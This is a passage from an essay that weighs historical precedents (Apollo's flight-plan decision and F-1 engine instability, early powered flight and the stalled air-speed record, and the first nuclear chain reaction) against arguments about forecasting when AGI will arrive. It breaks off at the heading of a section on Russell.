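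Wernher von Braun, whose centre in Alabama was developing the Saturn rockets, preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous. Several smaller rockets would carry the parts and fuel into Earth orbit, and the assembled ship would leave from there for the Moon. Von Braun hoped this approach would also lead to a space station. One early version might have needed as many as 15 launches in rapid succession, according to American Spacecraft's *Contending Modes*, and a very large ship would still have had to land on the Moon.

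Under the third plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two astronauts down. They return to the ship in the top half of the lander, which they then discard. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stay in orbit, which saves nearly 3 tonnes of fuel for every tonne left there. This reduces the weight at launch by far more, because the Saturn V weighed about 60 times as much as it could send to the Moon. But if the lander failed to meet the ship, the astronauts would die 240,000 miles from home.

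Other ideas were odder. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California wanted to land fuel tankers on the Moon first, then refuel the crew's return ship there. Two engineers at Bell Aerosystems suggested sending an astronaut one way and supplying him by rocket until someone worked out how to bring him back.

John Houbolt, an expert on aircraft structures at Langley, became the main advocate of lunar-orbit rendezvous. He calculated that it would cut the weight leaving Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5. When he presented this to NASA's leaders in December 1960, the spacecraft designer Max Faget jumped up and said, "His figures lie." A more polite critic in Gilruth's group conceded a saving of perhaps 20%.

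Estimates of 20% and more than half are very far apart for a problem in Newtonian mechanics. Both sides used the same equation but disagreed about the inputs, because a second spacecraft needs its own cabin, guidance and power supply, and nobody had yet designed one. The critics had a point, since one lander that Houbolt's colleagues sketched weighed 2,500 pounds and had an astronaut standing on an open platform, while the one that landed in 1969 weighed about 33,000. Houbolt answered that the rival designs would get heavier too, and the finished lander still fit on a single Saturn V.

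One committee after another rejected or ignored Houbolt's plan during 1961. None of the six voting members of one committee ranked it first, and one preferred refuelling on the Moon. Another committee refused to discuss the plan because the committee's instructions covered only Earth orbit. In November Houbolt asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" in a nine-page letter that bypassed his superiors and went to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator.

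Seamans had the plan studied again, and by then Gilruth's engineers were having trouble with the alternatives. The astronauts wanted to see where they were landing, but they would be sitting on top of a tall rocket stage, in a capsule built for re-entry. The engineers tried adding a porch, and then a glass bubble like a helicopter's. "It was a mess," Faget recalled. A separate lander could have windows in the right place. Von Braun switched to supporting the plan in June 1962, against the wishes of most of his staff, apparently because the programme could not move forward until somebody decided. NASA announced its choice on 11 July, although Kennedy's science adviser still opposed it.

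At that point no two crewed spacecraft had met in orbit, and none would for another three years. NASA could still choose an approach on paper because its engineers could calculate the orbits and draw the landers. AI researchers can rarely work out in advance which of two untried approaches will do better.

Participants disagree about how much depended on Houbolt. Gilruth said his group would have chosen the plan anyway. George Low, who ran NASA's early lunar studies, believed that Apollo would have failed with any other plan and that NASA might not have chosen this one without Houbolt's letter. Hansen mostly sides with Low. But other people had already had the idea. Yuri Kondratyuk described the basic scheme in Russia in 1916, and H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948. A team at the aircraft company Vought and another Langley engineer, William Michael, worked it out around 1960, and Soviet planners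 later adopted it. Somebody would probably have got the plan accepted eventually, which is good evidence for the path claim. The date was much less certain. Houbolt's division chief thought NASA would have taken several more years to adopt the plan without him, and the first landing beat Kennedy's deadline by only five months.

### An engine that destroyed itself

An F-1 test engine blew off both its fuel lines and burned up thirteen days before NASA announced its flight plan. The Saturn V's first stage needed five F-1s, and McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, says there was no "plan B" for reaching the Moon without the engine.

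The F-1 burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second. Both entered through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with rings of small holes. Jets from neighbouring holes collided and broke into droplets, which evaporated, mixed and burned.

This burning is never perfectly even. Where the pressure briefly rises, the fuel may evaporate and mix faster, so it burns faster and raises the pressure further. If the extra heat arrives in step with the pressure wave, the wave grows, just as a child's swing goes higher when each push is well timed. Engineers call this combustion instability. In the F-1, the wave usually spun around the chamber about 500 times a second.

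*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) combines the surviving records of the full-scale tests. Of 44 tests between January 1959 and May 1960, 20 became unstable without any provocation, and in all 20 the flames burned the injector. In 1962 NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, chose the three most promising injectors to develop further. All three were unstable, and in one of them the pressure swings reached four times the normal chamber pressure.

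Theory could not show how to stop the combustion instability because too many processes interacted. Jets broke up, droplets evaporated and gases mixed turbulently amid powerful sound waves, and each process affected the others on very different scales of length and time. Small models were of limited help because the frequency of the sound waves depends on the width of the chamber. Even in 1993, Oefelein and Yang considered the records of full-scale tests the best information available to designers.

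Theoretical research at Princeton indicated that the spinning wave got its energy from fuel burning close to the injector. So engineers enlarged the fuel holes, which made the fuel come out more slowly and in bigger drops that burned farther down the chamber.

They also fitted baffles, metal walls standing on the injector plate. The final design had walls three inches high that divided the plate into 13 compartments. No injector without baffles recovered from a disturbance, whatever its pattern of holes.

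Between October 1962 and September 1966, a programme called Project First carried out about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. Oefelein and Yang list 32 tested combinations of hole pattern and baffle arrangement for the injector, one of which accounts for 1,307 of the tests, or about two-thirds. The engineers found a promising design fairly early and spent most of their time adjusting its details. McCutcheon says the tests covered 210 injector designs, but that number is the product of 14 hole patterns and 15 baffle arrangements.

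### Bombs inside a running engine

Even a smooth test proved little, because the instability could appear at random. To be 95% sure that an engine fails less than once in 100 firings, engineers need about 300 firings in a row without a failure, and another 300 after every design change. With five engines on each rocket, a failure rate of one in 100 would still mean an engine failure on about one launch in 20.

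The engineers got round this by causing the instability themselves. They mounted a charge of less than a gram of explosive at the side of the chamber and set it off within about a second of the engine reaching full thrust. The blast roughly doubled the pressure for an instant. A good engine settled down again by itself, and the engineers measured how long it took. They could now compare two designs after a few firings:

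| Design | Average time to recover |
|---|---|
| The three starting designs | Did not recover |
| Larger fuel holes | 183 milliseconds, but anywhere from 10 to 530 |
| Slower fuel still, with the fuel jets meeting at a shallower angle | 27 milliseconds |
| A later version, before tilting the oxygen jets away from the baffles | About 60 milliseconds |
| The same version afterwards | Under 13 milliseconds |

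The requirement for the flight engine was 45 milliseconds. Oefelein and Yang credit the tilted jets most for the improvement in that later version. Tilting them meant changing a few holes beside each baffle.

Fixing one fault often caused another. A ring around the edge of the injector steadied the engine within 20 milliseconds but wasted too much fuel. The larger fuel holes caused irregular surges of pressure, which engineers traced mainly to the fuel sprayed along the chamber wall to cool it. Cutting back this spray also made the engine more efficient. A milder vibration then appeared, which the engineers called "buzz" and reduced without ever fully understanding it.

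The F-1 qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. According to NASA, 65 of them flew on 13 Saturn V rockets between 1967 and 1973 without any combustion instability. Sixty-five successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 4%, so the bomb tests are better evidence that the fix worked.

### Did engineers know what a bigger engine would do?

Evans writes that Apollo's engineers knew why rockets didn't explode, could model the pressures in the combustion chamber, and knew what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger. The history of the F-1 engine contradicts most of this. Its first injectors were based on those of the E-1, an earlier engine that had run at up to 300,000 pounds of thrust. At a million pounds, nearly half the tests were unstable. The specification called for a chamber pressure of 1,125 pounds per square inch, and McCutcheon writes that nobody had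 then achieved more than 520.

The oxygen pump caused similar trouble. Its impeller, the bladed wheel that drives the oxygen, was an enlarged copy of an older one. Pumps kept exploding, and the fires destroyed evidence of the cause. In November 1963 one failed without catching fire, and engineers who took it apart found that a blade had broken off. The larger impeller had been carrying much higher loads than the older one.

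Evans could reply that the F-1 had more than seven times the thrust of the H-1, the engine on the earlier Saturn rockets, so it is a poor test of a 25% increase. He could also say that theory predicted the engine's average performance well. When engineers ran the finished F-1 at up to 19% above its rated thrust, fuel efficiency improved by close to the calculated amount. However, they had to build an engine to learn whether it would hold together.

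Evans is therefore right that Apollo's engineers knew how far they had to go, but he overstates how well they understood their engines. They did much of their work the way he says AI researchers do, by building things and watching what happened, though they always knew how much thrust they needed. In 2024 Evans could say that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart. METR's time horizon now does that for the tasks it measures, but not for everything AGI would require.

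### Flying the whole rocket at once

Von Braun's team planned to flight-test the Saturn V one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed programme, ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which the first flight would carry three working stages and a real spacecraft. If the lower stages worked, the same launch would also test the upper ones, and NASA could skip a year or more of flights with dummy stages.

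The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, succeeded on 9 November 1967. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the first engine failure to a thin fuel line with a flexible section. In ground tests, frozen air had coated the line and damped its vibration, but in space no frost formed and the line shook until it broke. A wiring mistake had shut down the other engine. After more ground tests, NASA put three astronauts on the third Saturn V and sent them around the Moon that December.

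Mueller could take this risk because each part had already run many times on the ground. Rocketdyne tested every F-1 by itself, and then NASA fired all five together on the completed first stage. The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N-1, with all its stages from the start, but it had no stand for firing the complete 30-engine first stage. It launched the N-1 four times between 1969 and 1972, and every flight failed during the first stage's burn. Soviet engineers knew the same physics, had much the same flight plan, and had reached space before the Americans, so any use of Apollo as a precedent should include the N-1 as well as the Saturn V.

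### The money, and what followed

In 1966, the peak year, NASA received about 4.4% of all federal spending, more than ten times its share today. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its height. Apollo cost about $25 billion, or roughly $300 billion in today's money. According to American Spacecraft, the Air Force had offered in 1961 to land three men on the moon by 1967 for $7.5 billion. The first landing came two years later than that, and Apollo cost more than three times as much.

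NASA's budget was already falling when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July 1969. That September, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew presented plans that could have put people on Mars in the 1980s, and von Braun had proposed a landing in 1982. These plans would have seemed reasonable to anyone extrapolating from the previous eight years, in which Americans had gone from a 15-minute flight to a walk on the Moon. But President Nixon declined to pay for them. NASA cancelled three further Moon landings in 1970 and built no more Saturn Vs. The last one to fly launched the Skylab space station in May 1973, and nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972.

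The trend ended because the government stopped paying, although engineers had plenty of ideas left. They could not have predicted this from any measurement of rockets in 1969.

Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, shows that the date of a landing can be hard to predict even when the route is known. In a page written for Apollo's fiftieth anniversary, NASA promised a landing by 2024. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 but did not land. Under the plan NASA announced in February 2026, the next crew will practise docking with a lander in Earth orbit in 2027, and a landing will follow in 2028 at the earliest. SpaceX's Starship, one of the two landers under development, must first refuel in Earth orbit from perhaps ten or more tanker flights, which is similar to what von Braun was proposing in 1958.

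### The Moon and the ghetto

After 1969 people often asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon couldn't fix its inner cities. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson answered that the two problems were of different kinds. Everyone could agree on what counted as landing on the Moon, few people stood to lose from it, and engineers had strong science to draw on. By contrast, people disagreed about what the inner cities needed, any solution would hurt somebody's interests, and nobody really knew which measures would work. More money and better management would not have supplied that knowledge.

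His argument applies directly to Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis could fairly answer that general intelligence, unlike a Moon rocket, would by definition be useful for many things. Such an intelligence might well discover which ways of teaching children to read work best. But it would still have to test them on real children over full school years, and it could not settle what parents and taxpayers want from schools.

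Nelson's distinction also applies within AI research. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, so developers working on coding or mathematics have a target almost as definite as Kennedy's. The goal of matching people across most intellectual tasks is much vaguer, and researchers could disagree for years about whether a system has met it.

### The six questions

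By 1961, people knew that a trip to the Moon was physically possible because a probe had already made one. But Apollo had no single measure of progress. Engineers tracked hundreds of separate numbers, such as the lander's weight or an injector's recovery time, each with a target based on the flight plan. There was no overall curve to extend, so Apollo offers little support for the trend claim, even before 1969. Kennedy set his deadline because of rivalry with the Soviet Union.

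Tests were fast where speed mattered most. Project First averaged more than one full-scale firing a day for four years, and most firings were over within minutes. But the complete Saturn V rocket launched only 13 times, and a programme that had to learn everything from flights would have needed decades.

Government funding lasted just long enough for Apollo to reach the Moon. Nobody else wanted to buy a trip there, so no customers could replace that funding when Congress lost interest. Satellites, launched on smaller rockets from the same years, had paying customers in telephone companies and broadcasters, and that business kept growing through the 1970s while the Moon programme closed.

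NASA had several possible flight plans for reaching the Moon but no alternative to the F-1 engine. If the F-1 had stayed unstable, the Saturn V could not have flown under any of them.

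## Powered flight: building before theory, and a speed record that stopped

Apollo's planners could rely on a theory of motion nearly three centuries old. The aeroplane is the usual example of the opposite, a machine that flew before anyone could fully explain how. It is also a good test of the trend claim, because aviation bodies have certified speed records since 1906 and the 1976 record still stands.

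### Control before power

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, with his brother Orville, told a society of engineers in Chicago that a flying machine needed wings, power, and some way to balance and steer. He considered the first two largely solved (Wright 1901, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*). An 8,000-pound steam-powered machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could control it.

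The Wright brothers thought progress was slow because nobody had practised enough. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, but they estimated that he had spent only five hours in the air, or nine seconds per glide. Lilienthal steered by shifting his body, whereas the Wrights put a small movable surface in front of the wings to control climbing and diving, and twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. Before working on an engine, they planned to fly their glider like a kite in the steady winds of the North Carolina coast, with a pilot on board who could practise for hours.

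The glider lifted so little that in 1900 the hours of practice shrank to about two minutes. A bigger one in 1901 also disappointed them. The brothers had calculated its lift with the standard equation of the time:

lift = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*

Here *V* is the wind speed in miles per hour, *A* is the wing area in square feet, and *k* is the pressure, in pounds, on a flat plate of one square foot in a wind of one mile per hour. The coefficient *c* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and they took its value from Lilienthal's published table. For 308 square feet of wing at an angle of 3 degrees in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the equation gives 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds. That should have been enough to lift the glider and pilot, which together weighed 240 pounds, but the glider could not lift even its own 100 pounds at that angle in that wind.

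Wilbur listed several suspects in Chicago. Together they account for the missing lift almost exactly, if we use the value of *k* that the brothers eventually settled on:

| Correction, each added to those above | Lift in pounds |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| *k* is 0.0033, not 0.005 | 160 |
| The wind gauge read 15% too high | 121 |
| *c* was too high by nearly half | 81 |

The value of 0.005 came from John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who designed windmills. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, engineers had accepted it for almost 150 years. NASA puts the modern value at 0.00326 and notes that published figures ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. So some published values were already close to the right one, but a reader couldn't tell which ones without measuring.

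Back in Dayton, the brothers built a wind tunnel from a box and a fan, with two balances to measure lift and drag. They tried up to 200 small steel wings in quick tests, then studied 30 or 40 closely. NASA says they changed one feature at a time in these later tests. They found that Lilienthal's table was right for his short, rounded wings but did not apply to their longer, narrower ones.

The Wright brothers used the new data to design a glider that flew well in 1902, and then to design the propellers for a powered machine. Its longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they could stay up for half an hour and fly figures of eight.

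### Langley's engine

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had more resources than the Wrights. In the Bloomberg column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) notes that Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. His small unpiloted models had flown more than half a mile in 1896, but his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

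Mukunda blames Langley's failure on models that did not scale up. Making an aircraft four times as large in every dimension increases its wing area 16-fold but its weight 64-fold, so each square foot of wing must carry four times the load. Langley tested his full-sized design twice, both times with a man on board, while the Wrights made hundreds of glides in 1902 alone.

Mukunda applies this to AI, arguing that it has changed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting because those fields have plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires years-long experiments on living systems. He thinks AI will solve the problems with fast feedback first and be less valuable on the rest.

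His argument conflates a pilot's corrections in flight with a designer's corrections between flights. The Wrights knew from bicycles that a pilot could keep an unstable machine upright by constant small adjustments, but they used a wind tunnel to correct their design. The tunnel also complicates his conclusion, because it is an example of how researchers can sometimes make slow feedback faster. It replaced a summer's trip to North Carolina with a test lasting minutes. However, the Wrights could trust the tunnel only after they had flown a glider built from its results, and the equivalent check for a cancer drug is still a trial on patients.

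### Fifty years, or two

Many people had said that flight was impossible. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* cites a French astronomer who ruled it out in 1782 and an author who did so in 1847 on the evidence of "a thousand attempts". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* attributes similar opinions to the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1895 and to a 1903 *New York Times* editorial, which predicted that flight would take between one million and ten million years to achieve.

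Wilbur Wright was wrong too. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the shock of being wrong had made him give up prediction. But in January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he still insisted that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France.

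Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the fifty-year forecast to argue that even leading experts may not see a breakthrough coming. He thinks "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. He also thinks people can rarely predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead, so anyone waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near will wait too long.

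A reader's comment on the essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if flight had a 2% chance of arriving each year, a sensible forecaster would have said "fifty years" every year until it happened.

But Wilbur knew more than his forecast suggests. Within weeks of making it, he told the Chicago engineers that control was the one big problem left, and that a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably do. The machine that flew had twelve horsepower, so he was too optimistic about the engine, but he was right about control. He seems to have said "fifty years" because he was discouraged. Someone who ignored that number and studied his list of problems could have made a better forecast.

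The argument counts equally against confident predictions that AGI is close. In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive.

### Birds, brains and the Moon

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) uses flight to answer the common argument that matching the brain will take a long time because it is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo replies that all this was true of birds, yet aeroplanes flew without flapping or feathers, at a time when some observers still wondered how buzzards soar. He argues that evolution produces intricate designs even where a crude one would work, so the intricacy of the natural version is almost no evidence of how hard the artificial one is to build.

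Kokotajlo's research assistant plotted the power of engines against their weight and found that the first flights came at about the time engines matched the muscles of birds. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who flew first. With a good enough engine, even a clumsy design would work. He suggests that the equivalent milestone for AI may be an artificial neural network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

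Figures from the Chicago meeting support Kokotajlo on engines. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wilbur, said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that ratio, a twelve-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, more than the Wrights' whole aircraft. By 1901 builders had got steam engines down to 10 pounds per horsepower. Langley's failure shows that a powerful engine was not enough. Kokotajlo can accept this, since the Wrights succeeded within days.

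His milestone for AI is harder to use because he deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. He also calls the precedent weak evidence. Flight is only one case, and a stronger argument would require knowing how often inventors match a natural design soon after getting enough power.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who expects human-level AI to take far longer than most experts do, uses flight differently. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares the machine-learning systems of about 2020 to early aeroplanes. He expects these systems to improve enormously and change the world, but he thinks human-level intelligence will take a new invention, just as reaching the Moon took rockets rather than better aeroplanes.

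Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, the speed needed for orbit would double from about 8 to 16 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, this would square the ratio of a rocket's starting weight to its final weight. For an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the ratio would rise from about 14 to nearly 200, before allowing for air resistance. Two hundred years ago nobody could have calculated whether chemical rockets would be good enough, and Brooks thinks AI researchers are in the same position.

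This is a good argument against the date claim, but Brooks also says human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody can estimate the difficulty, it could also turn out to be small. He admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The history of flight can't settle the point in dispute, which is whether current AI resembles an aeroplane or an early rocket.

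### Was it alchemy?

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks without knowing why they worked.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that useful machines have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who later founded the theory of heat engines. LeCun also thought such complaints did harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years partly for lack of proof that they would work, even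 though they did work.

Rahimi was asking for less than a complete theory. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explain that they wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, instead of "trying things until they work". They report that changing only the order in which a computer added up numbers could lead the same training method to a very different result. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agrees that alchemical methods matter and speed up the work.

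The steam engine fits LeCun's account well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and Carnot published his theory in 1824. But Newcomen had some science to work with, since experimenters had shown in the 1650s how hard the atmosphere presses on a vacuum. Watt carefully measured the steam that Newcomen's design wasted by cooling its cylinder at every stroke. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which cut coal use by more than half.

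Thermodynamics later let engineers calculate how much more efficient their engines could become. A heat engine can turn at most 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub> of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 19% for steam at 100°C and 65% for steam at 600°C, so engineers knew that they needed hotter engines. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory in the 1890s, and his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, roughly twice the share that a good steam engine did.

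The aeroplane fits less neatly. The Wrights had Newton's laws, a lift equation of the right form and a table of measurements, but no explanation of why a curved wing lifts so well. Mathematicians in Germany and Russia worked that out between 1902 and 1906, and by 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had extended the theory to complete wings and explained why long, narrow ones waste less power. In 1935 Adolf Busemann calculated that swept-back wings would reduce drag near the speed of sound, before any aircraft was fast enough to need them.

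LeCun is therefore right that inventors need not wait for a theory. But the Wrights made no progress with the published figures until they did roughly what Rahimi recommends, testing simple models and changing one thing at a time. Building first can also work badly. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptographer's blog post on the dispute, compares cryptography before modern theory to alchemy. Cipher makers then could test their ciphers as much as they liked and still not know whether an enemy could break them.

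### How fast aeroplanes flew

The official speed record covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. These are some of its holders:

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Propeller | 204 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
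| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Propellers ran into a physical limit. A propeller's tip moves faster than the aircraft because it spins as well as travelling forward, and the propeller becomes much less efficient as the tip nears the speed of sound. In 1989 a piston-engined racer reached 850 km/h, only 13% faster than the 1939 record. But engineers had foreseen the problem. Frank Whittle, a British air force cadet, was already looking for an alternative in 1928, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany four months after the 1939 record was set.

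The record doubled about every eleven years between 1945 and 1965, then rose by 6% in the next eleven years and has not changed since. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted that aeroplanes would reach orbital speed by 1999. The SR-71 set the 1976 record but had first flown in 1964, so even that last increase reflected earlier progress.

Heat was the main physical obstacle. When a fast aircraft brings air to a stop, the air's absolute temperature rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2*M*², where *M* is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56°C, this gives 117°C at twice the speed of sound, 388°C at 3.2 times and over 1,000°C at five times. Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium to withstand the heat, and its engines could accept air at up to 427°C, the temperature reached at about 3.3 times the speed of sound.

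That was a limit on one kind of engine, and people had already flown much faster with another. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h. No government wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one, because missiles could shoot down fast bombers and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also attributes the end of the record to a lack of economic and regulatory will. The F-35 fighter is much newer than the SR-71 but flies at only about 1.6 times the speed of sound, because its buyers cared more about avoiding radar.

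### Concorde

Airlines had the same choice. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in three and a half hours. Its designers limited it to that speed largely because aluminium could not withstand the heat of flying faster. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003.

Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew them, with 14 aircraft between them. Supersonic flight creates extra drag, so Concorde needed about a tonne of fuel per passenger to fly from London to New York, several times as much per passenger as a full Boeing 747. It also made a loud boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options the same year. British Airways and Air France retired the fleet after a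 crash in 2000 killed 113 people and demand for air travel fell.

The 747 first flew three weeks before Concorde, and Boeing built more than 1,500 of them. Physics made supersonic travel expensive, and most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, but new ones burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger. A forecaster who measured aviation by speed would have concluded that progress had stopped, even though flying kept getting cheaper for decades.

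### The six questions

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. By 1901 engineers could calculate roughly how much power it would take to carry a person, and engines could supply it. The Wrights measured lift and drag directly, so they knew whether each change had helped.

The Wright brothers' tests were quick, and they probably spent less than $1,000 in total, all of it from their bicycle shop's earnings. Later work on fast aircraft was far more expensive. Governments funded most of it during the two world wars and the Cold War, and the speed record stalled once governments had other priorities.

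Early work on aviation earned no money. Wilbur Wright explained why by comparing aircraft with boats. A boat that goes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower still goes 4 miles an hour with one horsepower, so shipbuilders could start small and sell what they built. A flying machine with too little power doesn't leave the ground. AI is more like the boat, since customers already pay for systems that fall well short of AGI.

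Aviation had several independent groups of inventors, and Farman and others in France would probably have flown within a few years without the Wrights. It also had alternative engines. Jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit, and rockets could have raised the speed record further.

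## Nuclear energy: the bomb, the reactor and fusion

Nuclear physics has led to three very different outcomes. Scientists built an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Engineers then built power stations that work well but have mostly cost far more than their promoters expected. Fusion researchers have been working towards a power station since the 1950s and have yet to supply any electricity. Governments paid for much of the work in all three cases. The scientists also had much the same training, so their abilities don't explain the difference.

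### The chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists in his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, and so few hit one that the accelerator used vastly more energy than the reactions released.

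Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*. Rutherford's laboratory had also identified the neutron in early 1932 (Badash 1986), and because neutrons have no electric charge, nuclei do not repel them. While crossing a London street, Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would keep doubling. He later recalled that he did not yet see "just how" to go about it, in a passage quoted on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data.

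Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing whether such an element existed. His first candidate was beryllium. According to an interview on Web of Stories, inaccurate atomic weights had misled him into thinking that one of its neutrons was barely bound, and his experiments failed. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone concentrated on the problem for more than five years. Other physicists had little reason to join him because nobody had seen the kind of reaction he needed.

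In December 1938 even Szilard gave up, and told the British navy, which held his patent, that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same week Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, which is only a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the nucleus had split, and by the spring several groups had found that splitting released extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi had almost certainly split uranium in Rome in 1934 without noticing, so the discovery could easily have come four years earlier.

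Fermi still doubted that a chain reaction would work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

By 1941 Fermi and Szilard were stacking uranium and graphite into "piles" in New York. They tracked *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is below 1, each neutron fed into the pile leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, or about 8 when *k* is 0.87, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. Their 1941 measurements implied a *k* of 0.87 for a pile so large that no neutrons escaped. Purer materials raised that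 figure above 1 in the summer of 1942. On 2 December, in Chicago, Fermi's team brought *k* in a real pile to about 1.0006 and let the pile's power double every couple of minutes until it reached half a watt.

Szilard's concept worked only after beryllium had been tried and roughly thirty smaller piles had been built. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says it "worked the first time it was tried", which is true only if those attempts don't count. The smaller piles produced no useful power, but anyone who knew their *k* could see that a self-sustaining reaction was close.

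A bomb needed a much faster reaction. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, considered a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. If one neutron starts the reaction and the number of atoms splitting doubles at each step, the eightieth doubling splits about half a kilogram of uranium, and all eighty take millionths of a second. They thought a kilogram might be enough for a bomb. They were right that uranium-235 could make a bomb but badly underestimated how much it would take, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

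The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, spent about $2 billion, mostly on factories to produce the nuclear material. Its leaders did not know which method would work, so they paid for three ways of separating uranium-235 and for reactors to make plutonium. In July 1944 they abandoned their first plutonium design, which would have gone off too early and fizzled, and concentrated on compressing the plutonium with explosives. The new design worked at its first full test, on 16 July 1945.

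### What Russell takes from the story

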